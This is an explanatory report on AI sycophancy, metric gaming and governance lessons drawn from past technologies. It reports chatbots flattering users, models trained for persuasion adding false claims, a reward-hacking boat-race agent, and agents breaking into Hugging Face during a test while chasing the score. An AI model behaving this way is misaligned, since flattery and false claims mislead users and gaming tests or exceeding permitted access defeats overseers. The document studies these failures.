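The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral adviser, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured intentions after a single conversation, not what people later did. The evidence that users like sycophantic answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that these answers do lasting damage to their relationships.

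### Current tests of sycophancy

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's view than against it. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024, though a rise would be expected if users' preferences were steadily pushing companies towards flattery. Chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarise participants' choices. This does not contradict Cheng's results, because feeling more justified in a quarrel is different from making a more extreme choice.

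*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The increase was statistically clear but small, and the newest generation was no better than the oldest.

Sycophancy varies widely between different companies' models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models abandoned their position on a topic. The rate ranged from 5.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. All eight closed models, which users can reach only through the company that runs them, stayed at or below 17.5 per cent. More capable models tended to abandon their position less often, so the closed models' lower rates may partly reflect their greater capability.

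Researchers in Würzburg tested chatbots with 192 questions in which a user described manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asked for approval. The chatbots challenged the behaviour in nine cases out of ten but were more likely to agree in morally grey areas, according to the Bulgarian news report *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (БНТ Новини). This result is fairly reassuring, but the models were at least a year old, and each test was a single question and answer, whereas the most serious reported harms followed long conversations.

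The rates in these studies are not comparable, because one study counts changes of position, another counts endorsements and another counts reasons given. Together, the studies suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy but have not eliminated it.

### Training models to win an audience

Chatbot companies did not set out to train for flattery, but other businesses may deliberately train models to win customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages the majority preferred. In one version, the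 model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results for that version. Another AI model judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
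| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking statistic, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training. The summary also pairs some gains in popularity with increases in dishonesty from a different model or training method, which makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was.

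Still, misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The training rewarded winning and did not penalise false claims, so false details that helped a message win were more likely to recur. In tests, AI agents have likewise pursued a high score on a task instead of its purpose.

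### Advertising, lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers would not influence answers, that it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That same month, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

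Advertising gives an AI company a reason to prolong use, because it can earn more from each extra conversation. A company that charges a flat subscription gains nothing directly from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing. OpenAI's promise about time spent addresses this problem, but outsiders would need to see the company's internal targets and tests to check whether it is keeping that promise.

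American families have been suing over chatbots since 2024. That year, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, and in January 2026 it and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle this and several similar cases. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by late November 2025, including one from Adam Raine's parents.

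Section 230 probably gives chatbot companies less protection than it gives social media platforms, because a chatbot company's own product generates the text. Plaintiffs must still prove that the conversations caused the harm, which is difficult when the user was already ill.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires similar safeguards, adds break reminders for minors, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft would also have required companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that clause, which left companies free to maximise return visits.

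### A company's target to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests.

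| | Before the target | End of study, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

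The share of the increase caused by AI is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46 per cent by April 2026, and that a general upward trend at the company accounted for much of the rest of the increase. The average effect after adoption was about 42 per cent in their basic model, but only 14 to 18 per cent, and not statistically significant, in two models that compared each adopter only with colleagues who had not yet started. The researchers think those two models understate the benefit because it grows with use. Other firms may gain less, because this company let developers use as much AI as they liked, and spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

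The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Most coped by approving more changes without comment. Because the target rewarded only merged changes, effort shifted from careful review to merging, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict.

This has not yet produced obvious damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they did not open unusually many bug fixes soon after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear, and they do not show whether colleagues still understand the program. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that engineers disagree about what to do next. Some regard human review as the bottleneck that prevents them from benefiting from AI, and one company,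 StrongDM, forbids it in the instructions it gives its AI agents. Others want a person to remain accountable for every change. Automated review may be good enough, but counting merged pull requests cannot show whether it is.

### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated how each measure of the developers' work, through to the finished product, changed after the developers adopted AI tools.

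| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had multiplied output by 17, while one who counted releases would see a gain of 30 per cent. The gap is slightly exaggerated because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, the increase in commits is 140 per cent instead of 180.

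Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Their estimates imply that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what this means. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort spent on turning it into a product, both starting at 1 and equally important:

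output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and any amount beyond that adds almost nothing. The limit would rise if AI also took over some of the later work.

The researchers compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier because so many people now use AI privately that a current comparison group would be unreliable. Other changes between the two years could therefore have affected the results, although tests with ordinary programming tools did not show the same pattern.

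The number of software releases is only a proxy for usefulness. New apps have become more common in major app stores since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, so they may understate the benefit.

### Electricity for data centres

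More use of AI also requires more electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. These figures cover all data-centre computing, of which AI is a growing part. The load is concentrated in a few places. In the United States, data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

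*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a higher forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, which expects demand for data-centre capacity to grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent. The energy agency's projection is equivalent to an average of 108 gigawatts. The forecasts differ partly because data centres do not always run at full capacity, but McKinsey also expects faster growth. Such a large difference makes the forecasts a weak basis for deciding how many power stations to build.

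Company reports already show higher emissions. Schön and colleagues report that Microsoft's emissions have risen 29 per cent since 2020, mostly from building AI infrastructure, and that Google's were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019. Google's total covers the whole company, so it does not isolate the effect of AI.

A single short answer uses little energy. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini took 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third of the level a year earlier. A billion such requests a day would draw an average of 10 megawatts. Generating video, running agents for hours and training models take far more energy, and the estimate excludes training. Greater efficiency can encourage more use, which economists call a rebound effect. If each answer needs a thirty-third of the energy but people request fifty times as many, total consumption rises by about half.

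AI may also save energy by making factories, buildings and power grids more efficient. The International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, more than data centres would emit. These savings are only projected, whereas data centres are already using electricity.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Chatbots learned much of what they can do from public websites that volunteers write, and they now compete with those sites for readers. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on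 Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The decline was not limited to poor or repetitive questions.

The number of new questions fell from more than 100,000 a month in late 2022 to a few thousand by the end of 2025. The site had already been losing activity for years, and many beginners found its moderators unfriendly, so ChatGPT did not cause all of the decline.

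The programmers who left Stack Overflow did so mostly because they could get an answer from a chatbot in seconds, which is a real gain. But their private chats don't help others who later search for the same problem, as public answers would. This loss to later readers is an externality. It could eventually affect the chatbots too, since models will have fewer public discussions of new programming languages and tools to learn from. AI companies can partly replace these discussions with documentation, paid experts and code that a model has tested by running it.

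Wikipedia has lost less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and young people's preference for social video. The exact figure is uncertain because the foundation had to separate people from increasingly convincing bots. Someone who reads a correct summary of an article may be as well informed as someone who visits the page, but is less likely to correct a mistake in the article or donate. Some AI companies now pay the foundation for fast access to its articles, which helps with server costs but does not supply volunteer writers.

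## Whether these cases are a fair guide to new technologies

Northern cod, Soviet whaling and leaded petrol are well known because they ended badly. Histories like these can show how damage came about and which rules reduced it, but not how often maximising a measure does harm or how often warnings are right, because people seldom write histories of products that turned out to be safe.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

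Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, of which 100 do serious harm. Scientists warn about 80 of the harmful products and 120 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful products finds an early warning in 80 per cent of cases and may conclude that governments should have listened. But a regulator who hears a warning doesn't yet know whether the product is harmful, and only 80 of the 200 warnings, or 40 per cent, are right. If scientists had warned about only 20 harmless products, 80 per cent of their warnings would have been right, but the historian would have seen the same evidence.

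The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body. Its first 14 case studies, published in 2001, include fisheries, asbestos and CFCs, and the 20 added in 2013 include leaded petrol and DDT. All the 2001 cases were "false negatives", in which authorities had warnings but took no preventive action.

The editors asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regulators did, what the costs and benefits were, and what others could learn. The gap between warning and effective action was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Authors found the costs and benefits hardest to establish.

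The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws on the 2001 cases to advise governments to monitor health and the environment over long periods, compare alternatives, use local knowledge, keep regulators independent, and act on reasonable grounds for concern. It also warns against mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". British officials made this mistake over BSE, or mad cow disease, which scientists identified in 1986. The government's early position relied on cows not passing the disease to their calves, but researchers began to check this only in 1989 and eventually found that cows did pass it on.

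The lessons are sensible, but the agency had no comparison group. Regulators may have neglected local knowledge just as often with products that proved harmless, in which case the neglect would not explain the disasters. Many of the 2013 cases pointed to similar lessons, but this adds little support because most of them also involved ignored warnings.

### Counting false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not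 exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against losses from a crop disease that did less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

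The count discredits the critics' lists, which included global warming and the dead zone in the Gulf of Mexico. But the 88 cases are a collection of complaints rather than a sample of regulations, so 4 in 88 doesn't measure how often precautions prove unnecessary. Leaving out the undecided cases and those excluded for other reasons also raises the proportion of false alarms to 4 in 32, or one in eight.

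Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In reply, Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had classified risks as real on weak grounds, such as regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions or statistical associations that might not be causal. By those criteria, even a risk that did not exist could count as real.

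The large undecided group raises a similar problem, because it is very difficult to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A precaution against a harmless chemical could therefore stay in this group for decades. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

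Their definition also excludes alarms that do harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link. The case does not count as a regulatory false alarm because no government had restricted the vaccine, even though the false belief put people at risk.

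A list of controversies compiled before their outcomes were clear gives a better estimate of how often warnings are right. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of a book by Allan Mazur, describes how Mazur reassessed 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977. Using later evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That makes 58 per cent valid, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 41 to 74 per cent. The list still omits warnings that attracted little attention and hazards that nobody noticed.

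Mazur's verdicts also depend on his definitions. Hansen and Tickner credit seven of their 88 cases to him and accept none of the seven as a false alarm. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agencies or campaigners, while heavy news coverage did not indicate whether a warning was right. This is only a tendency, and Rachel Carson, who wrote about DDT as an independent author, is an exception.

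### The cost of too much caution

Some scientists wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm, a habit that the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises. How much evidence a government should require depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* when the warning is right, it is worth taking when the probability *p* that the warning is right satisfies

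*p* > *C*/*H*

A precaution that costs 10 and could prevent harm worth 100 is justified if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. One that costs 60 would need a chance above 60 per cent, slightly more than Mazur's average. But the cost, *C*, has to include any new dangers that the precaution creates. The National Academies note that treating excess caution as protective assumes, among other things, that it creates no significant new risks.

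The 1976 swine flu campaign did create a new danger. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign that December after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. One member of the advisory committee had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long. Their worry was reasonable, because the 1957 epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use.

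Nuclear power is a more costly example. Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, but lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. Most of that cost still came from premature deaths. By comparison, a United Nations-led group projected in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the most exposed people, although estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher.

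Germany is a clearer case than the United States, where critics often blame fear of accidents for its dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants. High borrowing costs and weak demand for electricity were major reasons. Precaution therefore explains only some of the deaths from coal that Americans burned in place of nuclear power.

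The European Environment Agency observed in 2001 that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. The reverse was true in Germany, where people could easily picture a reactor accident but could not identify the individuals who died from the extra coal smoke.

The psychologist Amy Orben describes a recurring cycle of worry about new media in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In her account, a new medium alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and researchers start again with little theory to build on. Before they reach a conclusion, another medium arrives and attention moves to that. Her paper opens with a 1941 study in which more than half of the children were judged to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

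Orben's account is a good reason to distrust early claims about harm from a new medium. It does not show that all such claims are false, because researchers who moved on from radio to television had not proved radio harmless. People also tend to remember the panics that now look silly, so her examples cannot be used to estimate how often such claims turn out to be right.

### What makes a historical comparison sound

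A comparison with an earlier technology is useful if the same cause is at work in both cases. Similar feelings of alarm or excitement are not enough. The choice of comparison can have practical consequences, since a judge who thinks of a platform as a newspaper will hold it responsible for more than a judge who thinks of it as a telephone company. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet regulation.

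*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some compare advanced computer chips with the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are physical goods that few suppliers can make, so a government could try to control who gets them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without the chips that produced it. Checking each step of the comparison shows that it supports tracking chips, but not assuming that control of chips is enough.

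Hatz argues that a comparison can be valuable even when the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid failed policies and lets them imagine ambitious proposals. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of the reviewed works, it believed the plan would preserve American dominance. This case can suggest what to look out for, but nuclear weapons have only one history, so nobody can test whether a fairer plan would have succeeded.

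A comparison can also be too general. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with other complex systems, in which feedback and chains of failure can turn a small fault into a large one. They do name mechanisms, such as how an algorithm that predicts house prices can influence the prices that later predictions rely on. But their examples of complex systems also include insect colonies, cities and financial markets, and a category that broad cannot by itself show which regulation will work.

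By the same test, some popular comparisons between environmental damage and online media are weak. The term "information pollution" fits poorly because a reader can disbelieve or forget a false story, whereas DDT builds up in the body. Attention is not much like a fish stock either, because using it up today does not reduce the hours available tomorrow. One stronger comparison is between Indonesian officials who pursued rice output and programmers who pursued merged code. Both neglected work that their targets did not count, which is the mechanism in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

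### Proving ecological and epistemic harm

Even where the mechanism is the same, damage to knowledge may be harder to prove than damage to nature. Researchers could estimate how many IQ points children lose at each level of lead because lead is the same substance in every child, whereas an hour on a social media feed shows different people different things. Counting false posts would miss some of the harm, since accurate stories can mislead people too, as some did about vaccines.

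Ice and sediments also preserve a record of lead levels before industry, but no comparable archive shows how well people understood the world before ranked feeds. Surveys are a partial substitute. The Pew Research Center compared Americans' answers to questions about current affairs in 1989 and 2007 and found that their knowledge had changed little, despite the spread of cable news and the internet. Repeating the same questions could reveal a later decline, but not what caused it. Ecological baselines can be poor too, as in China, which had no good count of its sparrows before the campaign to kill them.

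Environmental damage is not always easier to trace to its cause than harm from technology. Monitoring stations traced illegal emissions of CFCs, which are made in factories, to two Chinese provinces, but scientists still disagree about how much cold water contributed to the collapse of northern cod. Platforms are easier to study in one respect, because they can randomly assign millions of users to different feeds, whereas no researcher may deliberately expose children to lead. However, such trials miss effects that spread through a whole society.

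People also disagree more about what counts as epistemic damage. Hardly anyone disputes that a dead fish or a poisoned child is a loss, though people may argue over how many fish make a stock healthy. People often disagree about which side is misinformed in politics. They agree more easily when a false belief leads to physical harm, as when parents refuse a vaccine and their children catch measles. Doctors can count those cases, but researchers still have to show that a platform's ranking persuaded the parents, rather than a newspaper or a friend.

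## Which governance lessons hold for advanced AI

Proof of harm tends to come late, so people who want rules for AI usually base their arguments on earlier technologies. Social media is the most common comparison, but writers who use it disagree about how much regulation AI needs and how soon.

### What writers conclude from social media

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list five features of social media that they think harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of content, the difficulty of leaving a service, and monopoly. They consider the failure to regulate social media the biggest mistake, but believe there is still time to regulate AI. They propose disclosure rules, fines, antitrust action, a right to move one's data to a rival service, and AI tools built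 by governments.

They expected AI companies to put advertisements into conversations, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. The monopoly they also expected has been slower to develop, and OpenAI still has strong rivals. Antitrust action might make it easier to switch chatbots but not make them less flattering, because competition is one reason companies design them to please users.

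The Brookings essay on the documents that Frances Haugen copied from Facebook separates two problems. A company lacks *direct control* when its system does not do what the company wants. In 2021, for example, vaccine misinformation filled Facebook while Mark Zuckerberg was trying to promote vaccination. Society lacks *social control* when a system does what its owner wants but harms other people. Better engineering can solve only the first problem, so the essay proposes a federal AI Control Council that could demand impact assessments, run its own audits and experiments, and restrict dangerous systems. The United States still has no agency with all these powers.

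Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares generative AI with social media feature by feature. Both learn from their users, and outsiders cannot easily see how either determines what users see. But a chatbot usually gives one answer when someone asks, whereas a feed keeps supplying posts. A chatbot's developer also limits what it will say, so users may not notice what it leaves out. Appel, who has worked on two research projects with Meta, regards most of these differences as matters of degree. She recommends access for researchers, specialist safety staff, more social science and more expertise outside the United States.

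Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) present the case for light rules in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, warning that excessive regulation of AI could protect established companies from new rivals. American officials let industry take the lead in the 1990s, and Section 230 limited platforms' liability. Many people credit this approach with the internet's rapid growth, but nobody knows how the internet would have developed under other rules. The European Union gave hosting companies similar, though more conditional, protection in 2000 and produced few large platforms, so light liability alone cannot explain the American success. Kulothungan and colleagues also accept that fraud and monopolies later made targeted rules necessary.

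### How long binding limits took

The table covers the period from an early recorded warning about the particular product or fish stock to when a government or treaty first imposed a substantial legal duty to reduce the harm.

| Case | Warning | Binding limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922: US Public Health Service asks whether it is a serious menace to health | 1979: national limits on refineries take effect | 57 |
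| CFCs | 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their theory | 1989: Montreal Protocol takes effect | 15 |
| Northern cod | 1986: biologists working for inshore fishers dispute the official stock estimates | 1992: Canada closes the commercial fishery | 6 |
| Ranked feeds | 2016: a Google engineer proposes that YouTube stop recommending borderline videos | 2023: EU duties to reduce design risks begin for the largest platforms | 7 |
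| Chatbots | 2022: Anthropic develops a test for sycophancy | 2025: New York requires safeguards in companion chatbots | 3 |

Other dates would be defensible. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning. Counting from Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which criticised personalised feeds, would make that delay 12 years. Cod boats already had quotas in the 1970s, but officials set them too high.

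Recent rules came after shorter delays, but they are also weaker, so the shorter delays do not show that governments have become faster. EU law does not prohibit ranking by engagement, and New York's law covers suicidal thoughts and reminders that the chatbot is not a person, but not flattery. Even a short delay can be too long, as it was for the cod stock, which collapsed within six years.

### No single measure should decide a release

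Soviet whaling fleets counted rotting carcasses towards their output target, and OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users after it won an A/B test. In both cases, people inside the organisation had noticed something wrong, but decision-makers gave more weight to the target or the test result.

This lesson applies even more strongly to AI because the system being tested can exploit the measure. *The governance misspecification problem*, a law article, describes a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would have to finish the race to earn them. Instead, it drove in circles collecting bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

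In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to figure out how the test was scored.

Using several measures helps only if a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. If a company requires an average score of 65, a model that scores 95 for usefulness and 40 for honesty passes with 67.5. The same model fails if the company requires at least 60 on each measure. OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgments block a release, even when A/B results are good, works like the second rule.

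Regulators can make the same mistake as companies. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines with a theoretical speed of more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the measure stayed in force until 2006.

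Some AI rules use a similar measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match the ability of a model at that threshold with an eighth of the computing, and would not have to report the new model.

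A threshold is still easier to enforce than an instruction to build safe models, just as a speed limit is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely. *The governance misspecification problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly checking whether the measure still serves that purpose, and letting agencies update it quickly.

### Evidence should not stay inside the company

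The industry funded nearly all research on leaded petrol for about 40 years, while monitoring stations outside the industry's control exposed the illegal production of CFC-11. Independent evidence is harder to get for AI, because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, but an unreleased model runs only on its developer's computers. Publishing everything about the model could also help criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for showing sensitive evidence to selected outsiders, who then publish their conclusions.

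On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes the terms. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly when it disagrees with a removal. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

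OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, sets out what such access requires. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo has an interest in this work, but its conditions are reasonable. The 1925 inquiry into leaded petrol had similar problems, as it had too little time and its call for further research came to nothing.

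Funding and limits on contact with company staff could also reduce evaluators' independence. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, and that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them say they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. In either case, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

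Legal powers are more dependable because a company cannot withdraw them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) or 29 August according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

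The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations.

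Outside evidence matters at least as much for AI as it did for lead. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving AI auditors. Outsiders' access has improved since the summer of 2026, but the deepest access so far depends on one company's consent.

### Act while change is cheap

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this advice is hard to follow. People learn a technology's effects only after it has become hard to change, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. By the time Herbert Needleman measured lead in children's teeth, refineries and car makers had relied on lead additives in petrol for half a century. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to change instead of trying to predict every effect.

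An invented example shows the value of finding out early whether a product is harmful. Redesigning the product costs 10 today and 100 in five years, and if it is harmful it would do 50 of damage in the meantime. Redesigning now costs 10 whether or not the product is harmful. Waiting five years costs 150 if it is harmful and nothing if it is safe, so redesigning now is cheaper on average when the chance of harm is above about 7 per cent. Now suppose that monitoring costs 1 and shows within six months whether the product is harmful, when a redesign would cost 15 and the damage would have reached 5. Monitoring first is then cheapest on average if the chance of harm is between about 1 and 45 per cent.

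That calculation assumes that monitoring works faster than the product spreads. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. General-purpose models also have so many uses that nobody can list in advance what to monitor. AI is easier to change than petrol in one respect, because a company can alter a chatbot for every user in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The hospitals, banks and software that people have built around a model are much harder to change.

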